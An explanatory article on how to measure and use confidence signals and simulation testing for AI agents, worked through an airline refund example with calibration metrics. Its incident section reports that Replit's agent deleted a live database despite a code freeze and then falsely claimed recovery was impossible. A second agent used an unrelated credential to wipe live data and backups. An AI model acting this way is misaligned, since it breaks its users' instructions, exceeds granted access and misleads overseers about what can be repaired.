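# Confidence signals and simulation testing for AI agents that make operational decisions

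## What confidence and simulation are for when an AI agent acts

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that works toward a goal over several steps by calling tools and reading the results. A tool is ordinary software that the model triggers by writing a request in a fixed format, for example to look up a database record, make a payment, or run a command on a server. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the AI developer Anthropic of how people use its models, similarly defines agents as AI systems with tools that let them take actions.

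Companies now let agents approve refunds, change bookings, fix software and run business workflows. Two measures are meant to keep these decisions sound when conditions vary. One is a confidence signal, a number from 0 to 1 that represents the probability that an action or a whole task will succeed. The other is simulation, in which the operator runs the agent with invented customers and stand-ins for the real systems before it deals with real customers.

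### A refund agent at work

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) includes a test in which an agent handles cancellations and refunds for a fictional airline. The airline has a database of 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, six tools that change the records, seven that do not, and a written policy for the agent to follow. Under that policy, customers can cancel any reservation within 24 hours of booking, or later if the airline has cancelled the flight. Otherwise, they can still cancel business tickets, but they can cancel economy and basic economy tickets only if they have travel insurance and a health or weather reason, which the insurance covers.

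Suppose a customer writes that she wants to cancel an economy trip. The agent asks for her customer number, the reservation number and her reason, as the policy requires. She answers that her doctor has told her not to fly. The agent looks up the reservation with a tool and sees that she booked three weeks ago and bought insurance. It describes the cancellation and waits for her to say yes. Then it calls the cancellation tool, and the money goes back to her card within five to seven business days.

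That whole exchange is a run, usually called a "trajectory" in papers, which is one attempt by an agent at one task, with all its actions and the replies it received. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) write it as a sequence (s₀, a₁, o₁, …, aₙ, oₙ), where s₀ is the starting situation, each a is an action and each o is the reply from a tool or a person. The run as a whole has an outcome Y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

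The weak point in this run is the cancellation tool, because it does not check the policy. The policy text includes a warning about this and makes the agent responsible for checking. If the agent treats "I've changed my plans" as a covered reason, the tool cancels the trip anyway, the refund goes out as it would for a sick passenger, and nothing in the system flags an error.

A decision like this one is operational because it recurs, perhaps hundreds of times a day under the same rules, and changes records or money. It is also often hard to undo. The airline may have resold the seat by the time anyone notices, and recovering a refund takes staff time and loses goodwill. Fewer actions are strictly irreversible. In a sample of 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents, Anthropic found that only 0.8%, or about 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible and that 73% appeared to have a human in the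 loop in some way. These averages are reassuring, but an AI model made the classifications, and nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where a programmer can usually revert an edit. Anthropic also cautions that the averages can obscure the riskiest deployments.

### What a success rate leaves open

Suppose the airline tests its agent on 100 refund requests and the agent decides 65 of them correctly. This rate keeps the arithmetic simple, though no airline would accept it. When a new request comes in, the airline has to decide whether to let the agent's decision stand.

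The 65% describes the batch as a whole and does not distinguish between the requests in it. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) compares two models that are each right 90% of the time. If only one model's confidence drops on the 10% it gets wrong, that model is much more useful to whoever has to act on the answers, even though both are equally accurate.

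The same average can also come from different patterns of failure. The agent might always succeed on 65 of the requests and always fail on the other 35, or it might have a 65% chance of succeeding on each one. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k to separate these cases. It measures the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k independent attempts at the same task. With k = 8, the first agent scores 65% and the second scores 0.65⁸, or about 3%. An airline could identify the requests that the first agent always fails and send them to its staff, but it couldn't do this with the second agent, which might fail on any request. Real agents fall in between. In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded on more than 60% of *τ-bench*'s retail tasks on average but completed all eight attempts on fewer than 25%. Those scores are long out of date, but an operator still can't tell from an average which pattern produced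 it.

Confidence adds information about each case as it arrives. If the agent attaches 0.9 to one refund and 0.6 to another, the airline can let the first go through and pass the second to an employee, which is called a handover. But even when the number is accurate, the airline can't tell from it why the agent is unsure. The reason matters because, as Lin and colleagues point out, an ambiguous request calls for a question to the customer, whereas a missing fact calls for a lookup. The agent might attach 0.6 both to "cancel my trip" from a customer with two reservations and to a request from a customer whose flight status it has not checked.

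Simulation adds information about how the agent behaves under many conditions, before any real money moves. The operator has a second language model play the customer (a simulated user) and can make it curt, confused or insistent on a refund the policy forbids. The operator can also deliberately make tools fail or return false results (fault injection). Both methods test the agent's robustness, meaning how well its performance holds when inputs, tools or surroundings differ from the normal case. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures robustness separately from average success. Simulation also lets the operator repeat the same task more often than a real customer would tolerate. Yao and colleagues ran each of their retail tasks more than 40 times with the same model while preparing them.

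A simulated test can help the airline judge whether to trust the confidence signal, but not whether this afternoon's request is one of the failures. One refund is not enough to judge whether 0.9 was the right number, because a decision with a 90% chance of being right may still be wrong. Checking the number takes many decisions with known outcomes, and in a simulation the builders set the correct outcome of every task in advance.

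Operators will mostly have to do this checking themselves. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, though they offer their review as an illustration and may have missed isolated cases. Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) observe in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* that most research on the uncertainty of language models still concerns single questions with single answers, even as companies deploy agents on far more complex tasks.

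### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a technology entrepreneur, was trying out Replit's AI agent, which builds software from plain-language descriptions, on a project of his own. He had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing in the live system, but the agent deleted the live database. According to Fortune (2025), which drew on Lemkin's posts, this erased data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

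When Lemkin asked about restoring the data, the agent told him that it was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) reports that this was false, since he tried the rollback and it worked. The agent had given no confidence score and expressed no doubt, so a more trusting user might have given up on recoverable data.

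The agent also had nowhere to make mistakes safely. According to SaaStr, Lemkin's company, Replit's applications had until then used one database for both development testing and live customer data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced automatic separation of test and live data, better rollback and a mode in which the agent can only plan.

A confidence signal or a simulated test might not have prevented the loss. The agent acted against an instruction, and a low confidence score for the deletion would have helped only if another part of the system had stopped the command. Replit's main remedy was to remove the agent's default access to live data, which works however confident the agent is.

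However, a test environment protects live data only if the agent working in it cannot reach that data. In April 2026 a coding agent called Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, when it hit a problem with its login credentials. By the founder's account, it found a digital key in an unrelated file and used it to delete, in nine seconds, storage that turned out to hold the live database and the backups. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the hosting company, Railway, said it had restored the data.

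### Scoring a confidence signal

A confidence signal can be good in two largely independent ways, calibration and discrimination. A signal is calibrated if its confidence matches the frequency of success, so that about 80% of the cases that receive 0.8 succeed. Formally, Pr(Y = 1 | c = p) = p for every value p that the confidence c takes, where Y = 1 means success. Discrimination is how well the signal ranks successes above failures, regardless of the specific confidence values.

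Suppose the agent used only two confidence values for the 100 refund decisions discussed earlier, 65 of which were right. It gave 60 decisions a confidence of 0.9, and 45 of those (75%) were right. It gave the other 40 a confidence of 0.6, and 20 of those (50%) were right.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures calibration. An evaluator groups the decisions by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its share of the decisions:

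ECE = 0.60 × |0.75 − 0.90| + 0.40 × |0.50 − 0.60| = 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13

Lower is better, and 0 means no gap anywhere. The agent's confidence is off by 13 percentage points on average, and in this case it is always too high.

The Brier score is calculated without grouping decisions. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, counting a right decision as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and lower is better here too. Each of the 45 right decisions at 0.9 contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and each of the 15 wrong ones contributes 0.9² = 0.81. At 0.6, the 20 right decisions contribute 0.16 each and the 20 wrong ones 0.36 each. The sum is 0.45 + 12.15 + 3.20 + 7.20 = 23, more than half of which comes from the 15 wrong decisions at 0.9. Dividing by the 100 decisions gives a score of 0.23.

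AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With 65 successes and 35 failures, there are 65 × 35 = 2,275 pairs. The success has the higher confidence in 45 × 20 = 900 of them. Another 1,075 pairs are tied, and a tie usually counts as half, so the AUROC is (900 + 537.5) / 2,275, or about 0.63.

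An agent's AUROC depends on how ties are counted, so the convention is worth checking. Applied literally, the formula in Rabanser and colleagues' paper gives ties no credit and would yield 0.40 on these refunds, which looks worse than guessing. Ties are common in practice. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six language models to state their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 and found that each model's three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its answers.

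Suppose another agent makes the same decisions but attaches a confidence of 0.65 to every one. It is right 65% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of exactly 0. Its Brier score is 0.65 × 0.35² + 0.35 × 0.65² = 0.2275, slightly better than the original agent's 0.23. But all its pairs are ties, so its AUROC is 0.5 and its confidence is useless for choosing which cases to check. If the airline has staff to check 40 of the 100 refunds, it can use the original agent's confidence to choose the 40 at 0.6, which leaves 15 wrong decisions among the 60 that go through. With 0.65 on every decision, the airline can only choose at random, and it should expect 21 wrong decisions among the 60.

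The table adds two more signals for the same 100 decisions, to show how far the scores can move apart.

| Confidence on the 60 and on the 40 | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.2300 | 0.63 |
| 0.65 and 0.65 | 0 | 0.2275 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 and 0.50 | 0 | 0.2125 | 0.63 |
| 0.99 and 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.63 |

The constant 0.65 gets a better Brier score than the original signal. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that the Brier score, unlike ECE, is a proper scoring rule, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. But this doesn't guarantee that the more useful of two flawed signals scores better. Lin and colleagues describe a decomposition, due to the meteorologist Allan Murphy, that shows why. The Brier score equals a penalty for miscalibration, minus a reward for separating easy cases from hard ones,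 plus a term that depends only on the overall success rate. For the original agent this is 0.0175 − 0.0150 + 0.2275 = 0.23, because the penalty for its inflated numbers is slightly larger than the reward for separating cases. For the constant signal, both the penalty and the reward are zero, so its score is 0.2275.

The inflated numbers are also easier to fix than the constant signal. If the airline reads every 0.9 as 0.75 and every 0.6 as 0.5, it gets the third row of the table, which has the best Brier score of the four and keeps the same ranking. Relabelling cannot fix the constant signal because it has only one value.

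AUROC, in contrast, doesn't detect miscalibration. The signal in the last row gives near-certain confidence to every decision, including a group that is wrong half the time, and its AUROC is the same 0.63. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense therefore consider ranking less useful for deployment than calibration, but that seems too general. An airline that only wants to know which 40 refunds to check needs the ranking and could ignore the confidence values. It needs accurate values once it weighs the cost of an error against the cost of a check. On a $400 refund, a confidence of 0.9 implies an expected loss of $40, while the true accuracy of 0.75 implies $100.

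### How grouping changes the ECE

In the refund example the groups were obvious, because the agent used only two values. When a signal has many values, the evaluator has to sort the decisions into bins, such as ten bins of equal width from 0 to 1, and the choice of bins can affect the score. It doesn't affect the score in the refund example. Putting all 100 refunds in one bin gives an average confidence of 0.78 and a success rate of 0.65, so the gap is still 0.13, because the agent was overconfident in both groups.

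Errors in opposite directions can cancel when they fall in the same bin. For example, an agent might make 50 refunds with confidence 0.65, of which 40 are right, and 50 with confidence 0.75, of which 30 are right. With ten equal bins, the two groups are in separate bins, each with a gap of 0.15, so the ECE is 0.15. With five bins, both groups fall between 0.6 and 0.8, where average confidence and success rate are both 0.70, so the ECE is 0. Yet the signal is worse than random for picking cases, with an AUROC of 0.38, because the agent does better on the refunds it is less sure of.

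The choice of bins usually affects ECE less on real data. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reports the ECE of a decision model called Laya under five binning rules, ranging from 0.133 with five equal-width bins to 0.156 with twenty. The model's original confidences were worse calibrated than two corrected versions under every rule. But *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) shows that changing the number of bins alone can reverse which of two predictors looks better calibrated.

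Small samples also make ECE less reliable, and tests of agents tend to be small because each run takes many steps and costs money. The airline half of *τ-bench* has 50 tasks, an average of five per bin if there are ten bins. Even a perfectly calibrated agent would look miscalibrated in a test that small. If a bin holds ten decisions that each have a true 80% chance of success, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.10 between the agent's confidence and its success rate. An ECE of 0.10 from such a test is therefore weak evidence that the agent is miscalibrated, and an operator comparing two agents needs to know the binning rule and the number of runs behind each figure.

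## Ways to obtain a confidence estimate from a language model

Operators can use ECE, the Brier score and AUROC to grade any confidence signal. They can get a confidence estimate from a language model in four main ways. They can ask the model for one, read the probabilities the model gave to the words it wrote, run the model several times and measure how often the results agree, or train a small classifier on the model's internal activations. Asking the model and running it several times require only its text output, so these methods work with any model. Reading probabilities or activations requires data that many AI companies do not give their customers.

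### Asking the model for a number

Stated confidence, which most papers call "verbalized confidence", is a number the model gives when asked how confident it is. A prompt in *I-CALM* (2026) has the model rate its answer with a decimal from 0 (no confidence) to 1 (certainty), and a program then reads the number from the reply. This adds a few words of output, or one extra call if the operator asks after the agent has acted. In *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2026) instead asked agents whether the task had succeeded and how likely this verdict was to be right. A "no" with a probability of 0.8 then counts as a confidence of 0.2 in success.

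*Just Ask for Calibration* (Katherine Tian and colleagues, 2023) tested asking models to write their confidence as a number. These numbers were better calibrated than the models' word probabilities, particularly in models tuned on human preferences, according to *Fine-grained Confidence Estimation for Spurious Correctness Detection in Large Language Models* (Ishii, Inoue and colleagues, 2025).

Stated confidence is just more text from the same model, and nothing ties it to the computation that produced the answer. Lin and colleagues describe it as systematically too high and often rounded. They add that it depends on the wording of the prompt and can shift towards what the reader seems to prefer. Rounding also gives many answers the same score. In *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023) found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, stated exactly 0.9 on half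 of their questions. Estimating confidence is harder for agents because they must also predict how the tool or customer will respond to an action.

### Reading token probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Before each token it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and then it picks one. If the output has L tokens and the model gave the j-th token a probability of pⱼ, the probability of the whole output is the product p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L. This product shrinks with length. Twenty tokens at 0.97 each give 0.54 and a hundred give 0.05, although the model was equally sure of every token. The usual remedy is to take the geometric mean, known as the length-normalized sequence probability:

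c = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L)^(1/L) = exp[(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L) / L]

Both outputs now score 0.97. The method adds almost no computation, since the model computes these probabilities anyway, but it works only if the provider returns them.

Averaging token probabilities can hide uncertainty about the one token that matters. Suppose a customer with two reservations writes "cancel my trip", and the agent produces a cancellation call of 20 tokens. Nineteen are near-certain, and the one that decides which reservation to cancel has a probability of 0.5. The geometric mean is 0.5^(1/20), or about 0.97, which is the same score the call would get if every token had a probability of about 0.97. To address this, *Proxy Confidence* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2026) scores only the values that the agent fills in, such as the reservation number, and skips the fixed format around them.

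The operator can also ask the model whether its answer is true and read the confidence from the token probabilities. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues showed a model a question with an answer it had proposed, asked whether the answer was true, and used the probability of the token "True" as the confidence. This measure, called P(True), was better calibrated in larger models and when the prompt also included other answers the model had sampled. The study also found that large models were roughly calibrated on multiple-choice questions, given suitable prompts, but that training on human feedback could make their self-assessments more overconfident.

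The probability a model assigns to its verdict seems to contain information that is lost when the model writes its confidence as a number. Zhao and colleagues had Qwen3-32B, an open model, judge other agents' actions. They measured its confidence both by having it write a number from 0 to 100 and by reading the probability of its one-word verdict. With the same model and prompt content, the probability had an AUROC 0.09 to 0.18 higher than the written number on five of six datasets. The gain was only 0.02 on the sixth, where the request lacked a required detail.

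### Measuring agreement among repeated samples

A model that picks its tokens with some randomness can give different answers to the same question. The operator can sample k answers and use the share that match the most common one as the confidence estimate. This method needs only the model's text output, but it takes about k times as much compute as a single answer.

The operator must decide which answers are the same before counting them. Suppose the airline asks its agent ten times when a refund will arrive. Four replies are "in five to seven business days", three are "it takes 5–7 business days", one is "between five and seven working days" and two are "immediately". The most common wording has a share of only 0.4, but eight of the ten replies mean the same thing.

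Semantic entropy measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings. Lorenz Kuhn and colleagues introduced it in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023). A second model, trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, compares the answers in pairs and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. The probability p(C) of a group C is the sum of the probabilities of the answers in it, and the semantic entropy is

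SE = −Σ p(C) log p(C)

where the sum runs over the groups. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues, writing in *Nature* in 2024, also used a version that replaces the probabilities with simple counts, so that it works on text alone.

In the refund example, the counts give two groups with shares of 0.8 and 0.2, so SE = −0.8 log 0.8 − 0.2 log 0.2 = 0.50, using natural logarithms. Treating each wording as a separate answer gives shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 and an entropy of 1.28. If the four wordings had named four different dates, both entropies would be 1.28. Only the semantic entropy distinguishes an agent that paraphrases from one that guesses. Semantic entropy runs from 0, when all ten answers agree, to log 10 = 2.30, when all ten differ, so it is not a probability. An operator who needs a number between 0 and 1 can take the share of the largest group, here 0.8.

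Ten answers form 45 pairs, so checking each pair in both directions takes up to 90 comparisons. Mistakes by the model that compares the answers can also put them in the wrong groups. A more basic limit is that semantic entropy measures only how much the answers agree in meaning, so an agent that gives the same wrong answer ten times has a semantic entropy of 0.

This limit matters more when a model's outputs hardly vary. In one family of commercial models, Zhao and colleagues found that 94% to 96% of resampled tool calls were identical, and agreement among five samples had an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.62. In a family of open models whose outputs varied more, the AUROC was 0.76 to 0.81.

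### When two actions count as the same

A model can judge whether two text answers mean the same thing. Actions are harder to compare because the comparison depends on their effects. Lin and colleagues point out that two differently written database queries can return the same result, and that two identical calls can have different results if the system changes between them. Whether two clicks on a website are equivalent depends on the agent's goal. Semantic entropy over actions therefore needs a separate definition of equivalence for each kind of task.

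Bouchard and Chauhan tried several substitutes. One measures the agreement between two runs by dividing the number of distinct tools used in both by the number used in at least one. If one run looks up the customer, looks up the reservation and cancels it, and another skips the customer lookup, their agreement is 2/3, even if both cancel the right reservation. If both runs use the same tools but cancel different reservations, their agreement is 1, because the measure doesn't include the values passed to the tools.

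They also had a language model read two complete runs and decide whether they reached the same outcome. On 1,365 pairs that they could check against the final database, 88% of the pairs the model called equivalent were equivalent, and it found 93% of all equivalent pairs. But even accurate comparisons can produce misleading confidence estimates when an agent usually fails. On telecom support tasks where GPT-4o mini succeeded 11% of the time, the resulting confidence had an AUROC of 0.34, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, because most comparisons were between two failed runs.

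Repetition is also difficult when an agent changes records. The airline can sample a cancellation tool call ten times and execute it once. Repeating a whole run would cancel the trip again, so the airline would have to repeat runs on a copy of its systems.

Extra runs improved confidence estimates only slightly in Bouchard and Chauhan's main comparison. They tested five models, most of them small or old, on 478 tasks from two benchmarks, including τ²-bench, the successor to *τ-bench*, and reran each task three times. The average AUROC was 0.628 for token probabilities, 0.691 for the model's assessment of its own run (as a stated number or as P(True)), and 0.705 for agreement between the actions in different runs. Each average uses the best variant for each model and set of tasks. An operator would not know which variant that was in advance, so real performance would probably be lower. No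 family of methods was reliable across all models and tasks. On the airline tasks, for example, the AUROC of P(True) ranged from 0.23 to 0.66 depending on the model.

The methods ranked differently on short factual answers, where it is easy to tell whether two answers are the same. Ishii and colleagues measured confidence in the individual facts behind answers to 1,000 Japanese questions. For GPT-4.1 mini, the ECE was 0.095 for token probabilities, 0.172 for agreement among ten samples and 0.297 for stated confidence. For the even smaller GPT-4.1 nano, agreement had a lower ECE than token probabilities (0.096 against 0.140). I would test either ranking on a new model before relying on it.

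### Training a classifier on internal activations

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A probe is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict whether the model's output is right. Training a probe requires access to the activations and a set of past cases with known outcomes.

Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026), in *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, built probes for whole agent runs. For each action, they took the last layer's activations at the action's final token and averaged them over the run. They left out the command that submits the finished work, so that the probe could not learn from the form of the ending. They then compressed the average to 64 numbers, u, and fitted a logistic regression,

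c = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·u + b))

in which training sets the weights w and the constant b to match known successes and failures. A last step adjusted the output to observed success rates. Their second method ignores what the activations are and tracks how they move, using 28 measurements such as how sharply the list of numbers changes direction from one step to the next.

The agents ran on three open coding models with about 7 to 14 billion parameters, two from the Qwen2.5-Coder family and one from DeepSeek. They had up to ten turns to solve each of 200 tasks in Bash (the command language of Linux computers), 1,014 database queries in SQL and 971 Python exercises. The researchers compared the probes with two signals built from token probabilities: the average probability over the run, and a classifier using 48 features of how the probabilities change during the run. They tested every method on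 runs that were not used to train it. The table gives the AUROC.

| Agent model | Task | Success rate | Average token probability | 48 token-probability features | Movement of activations | Activations at actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B | Bash | 33.5% | 0.627 | 0.743 | 0.761 | 0.814 |
| Qwen 14B | SQL | 71.3% | 0.624 | 0.743 | 0.771 | 0.842 |
| Qwen 14B | Python | 51.0% | 0.555 | 0.655 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
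| Qwen 7B | Bash | 30.3% | 0.510 | 0.575 | 0.629 | 0.704 |
| Qwen 7B | SQL | 67.4% | 0.702 | 0.800 | 0.786 | 0.837 |
| Qwen 7B | Python | 47.3% | 0.509 | 0.684 | 0.659 | 0.718 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B | Bash | 22.5% | 0.482 | 0.698 | 0.727 | 0.650 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B | SQL | 50.0% | 0.454 | 0.726 | 0.624 | 0.788 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B | Python | 35.6% | 0.520 | 0.645 | 0.670 | 0.784 |

One of the activation methods has the best AUROC and the best Brier score in every row. The probe on actions leads in eight rows and beats the 48 features by 0.06 on average. The token-probability signals have the lowest ECE in six of the nine rows. On DeepSeek's Python runs, the average token probability has an ECE of 0.002 and an AUROC of 0.52, so it is well calibrated but discriminates little better than chance, much like the airline agent that gave every refund a confidence of 0.65.

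These results come from small models on coding tasks, and the comparison doesn't include stated confidence or repeated sampling. Mammen and colleagues also trained and tested each probe on the same model and the same kind of task, so an operator can't assume a probe trained on database queries would work on refunds. They estimate that a probe adds less than 0.05 milliseconds per action and suggest using it to call in a person before a bad action executes. But they tested the probes only on finished runs, averaging the activations over all the actions.

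### Why commercial models hide these signals

Activations rarely leave the computer that produces them. Mammen and colleagues explain that software that serves models at high speed discards activations as soon as the model has picked its next token, to save memory bandwidth. AI companies probably also have a commercial reason to withhold activations, which, like token probabilities, would help a competitor copy a model.

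Access to token probabilities varies with the model, the host and the settings. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) lists Anthropic's Claude among the models that return none. Google's interface for Gemini doesn't return them either, but its cloud service Vertex AI does, according to *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026). Token probabilities can be unavailable even for models with public weights. Ishii and colleagues had none for Llama 4 Maverick and Phi-4 because the Microsoft service that hosted the models did not expose them.

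The main obstacle to getting token probabilities from OpenAI's models is reasoning, the intermediate text that newer models write before they answer. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer on the company's forum quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models" (logprobs are the logarithms of token probabilities). Another developer, in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, got them by switching reasoning off, but lost them again when the output had to follow a fixed structure. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, customers cannot switch reasoning off in that model or in GPT-6.1 Sol, so token probabilities are probably unavailable for both. *MADRAG* (2026), a system for grading essays, works around the restriction by using token probabilities where it can and stated confidence for GPT-5.

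### Using a second model as a surrogate

An operator who cannot see an agent's probabilities can use those of an open model instead. In 2023, Shrivastava and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Llama 2, an open model, the same questions and used Llama 2's confidence in its own answers as the confidence estimate for GPT-4's. They scored each signal by the accuracy of the answers that remain when the least confident ones are dropped, averaged over all possible cut-offs. Random confidence would have scored 73.5%, GPT-4's stated confidence scored 80.5% and Llama 2's probabilities scored 82.1%. Llama 2's probabilities were useful even though it was the weaker model, because questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another. Combining the two signals raised the score to 83.4%. Even a tiny weight on Llama 2's probabilities helped, because they separated the many answers for which GPT-4 had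 stated the same confidence.

Zhao and colleagues adapted the idea to agents by having the surrogate score the agent's exact tool call. The surrogate receives the same conversation and tool descriptions as the agent, followed by the proposed call, and the operator reads the probability the surrogate assigns to each value in the call. Because the surrogate doesn't generate any text, a 14-billion-parameter model on one graphics processor typically took 0.12 to 0.16 seconds per call.

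A high probability can simply mean that a value is common. If most of the airline's tickets are economy, the surrogate might give "economy" a probability of 0.9 whatever the customer wrote. To correct for this, Zhao and colleagues also compute the probability with the customer's request removed, and subtract:

score = log P(value | everything) − log P(value | everything except the request)

The score for "economy" is log 0.9 − log 0.9 = 0, so the request provides no support for it. If the probability of a reservation number rises from 0.02 to 0.6 when the surrogate is given the request, the score is log 30, or about 3.4. The operator can also ask the surrogate whether the call is correct and use the probability it assigns to "yes". This works better when the whole call is wrong, rather than a single value in it.

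How much this helps depends on the agent and the task. Across five datasets, the surrogate's verdict beat the agent's stated confidence by only 0.022 in AUROC. On 139 solutions to hard programming problems, the surrogate's verdict reached 0.825 and stated confidence 0.598, though the surrogate there was a large open model. On simple tool calls by three other agents, the score with the request subtracted beat stated confidence by 0.07 to 0.28.

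The surrogate can also give a mistake a higher probability than the correct call when the mistake looks natural and the correct call is unusual. The operator therefore needs some cases with known outcomes to check whether a higher probability indicates a correct call or a mistake. The surrogate also cannot score a call that the agent never made. Zhao and colleagues report that the method fails on τ²-bench, where the typical error is a missing step.

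King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, got much weaker results from a surrogate when they used the length-normalized probability of an agent's final action to predict whether the whole run had succeeded. The AUROC was 0.47 on software repairs, 0.61 on business workflows and 0.46 on tasks that require specialized skills. The ECE on software repairs was a fairly good 0.10, but only because the surrogate's values clustered around 0.69, close to the success rate of 73%. These results are compatible with those of Zhao and colleagues, who mostly judged calls on their own correctness, because a final action can look natural even after an earlier step has gone wrong.

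A surrogate also needs the exact text the agent received at each step, which commercial agent software does not always reveal. For that reason, King and colleagues left the surrogate out of their tests on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code.

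## Why confidence in each step does not give confidence in the whole task

The methods above can assign a number to every action an agent takes, but an operator usually wants to know whether the whole task will succeed. Multiplying the probabilities for each step can be misleading. If the refund agent takes twenty steps and has a 95% chance of getting each one right, multiplying gives a chance of 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36, of getting them all right.

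This is correct if the task needs every step to succeed, if success at each step is independent of success at the others, and if 95% is the true rate. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) starts from these assumptions to show how much small gains in accuracy matter over long tasks. An agent has an even chance of completing about 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step, and about 138 steps at 99.5%. But in the paper's experiments, real models did not keep a constant accuracy and sometimes corrected their mistakes. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats multiplication as a useful baseline that experiments have not confirmed.

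### Steps that succeed or fail together

Lin and colleagues use a coin toss to prove that multiplying step confidences can give the wrong confidence for the whole task, even when the confidence in every step is perfectly calibrated. In their example, a task has two steps that must both succeed, and one toss of a fair coin decides both. Each step succeeds half the time, so the right confidence for each is 0.5, and the product is 0.25. If both steps succeed on heads, the task succeeds half the time. If the first succeeds on heads and the second on tails, the task never succeeds. The step confidences are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only those two numbers can be right in both.

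The missing information is the correlation ρ between the steps. If they succeed with probabilities p₁ and p₂, then

Pr(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The coin examples have ρ = 1 and ρ = −1, which give 0.25 + 0.25 and 0.25 − 0.25. For a less extreme case, suppose the refund agent picks the right reservation 90% of the time and applies the policy correctly 80% of the time. The product is 0.72. A muddled customer message makes both steps harder, so they tend to fail together. With ρ = 0.5, the chance that both succeed is 0.72 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.78.

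With two fairly reliable steps, correlation between their failures can't change the task's success rate much. If one step succeeds in 80% of runs and the other in 90%, the agent completes between 70% and 80% of its tasks. With twenty steps that each succeed in 95% of runs, the rate can be anywhere from 0% to 95%. The agent completes 95% of its tasks if all the failures fall in the same 5% of runs, and none if every failure falls in a different run, because the twenty steps' 5% failure rates then add up to 100% of runs.

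Agents are more likely to make an error right after another error. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software engineering and 5.3% in computer use. After a wrong step, the rates were 40.4% and 58.1%. Some of this difference is probably because hard tasks produce more errors throughout. But earlier errors also seem to cause some of the later ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which planting wrong outputs in a model's history lowered its later accuracy.

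For a given average accuracy, clustered errors make a long task more likely to finish without a mistake than multiplying the step accuracies suggests. An agent with the software engineering rates would get about 4.8% of its steps wrong in the long run, so multiplying gives a 20-step task a 0.952²⁰, or 0.37, chance of having no mistakes. But the 40.4% error rate applies only after a mistake, so the chance of a run without mistakes is 0.952 for the first step multiplied by 0.97 for each of the other nineteen, which comes to 0.53.

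*Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports a result that seems to contradict this. Qwen3 30B, an open model, completed 75.8% of short tasks. Multiplication gives a predicted rate of 0.758⁴ = 33.0% for tasks about four times as long, but the model completed only 22.2% of them. The paper attributes the shortfall to errors that persist, but once one error has made a run fail, later errors can't lower the completion rate further. A likelier explanation is that steps in long tasks are less reliable even when no earlier step has gone wrong. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that step accuracy in long runs fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last, although those figures include steps taken after an error.

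### The probabilities that do multiply

There is an exact product for a task that needs every step to succeed:

Pr(success) = q₁ × q₂ × … × q_T

Here T is the number of steps and q_t is the chance that step t succeeds given that all the earlier steps succeeded. When one coin flip decides both steps of a two-step task, q₁ is 0.5. If both steps succeed on the same side of the coin, q₂ is 1 and the chance that the whole task succeeds, q₁q₂, is 0.5. If they succeed on opposite sides, q₂ is 0 and so is the product.

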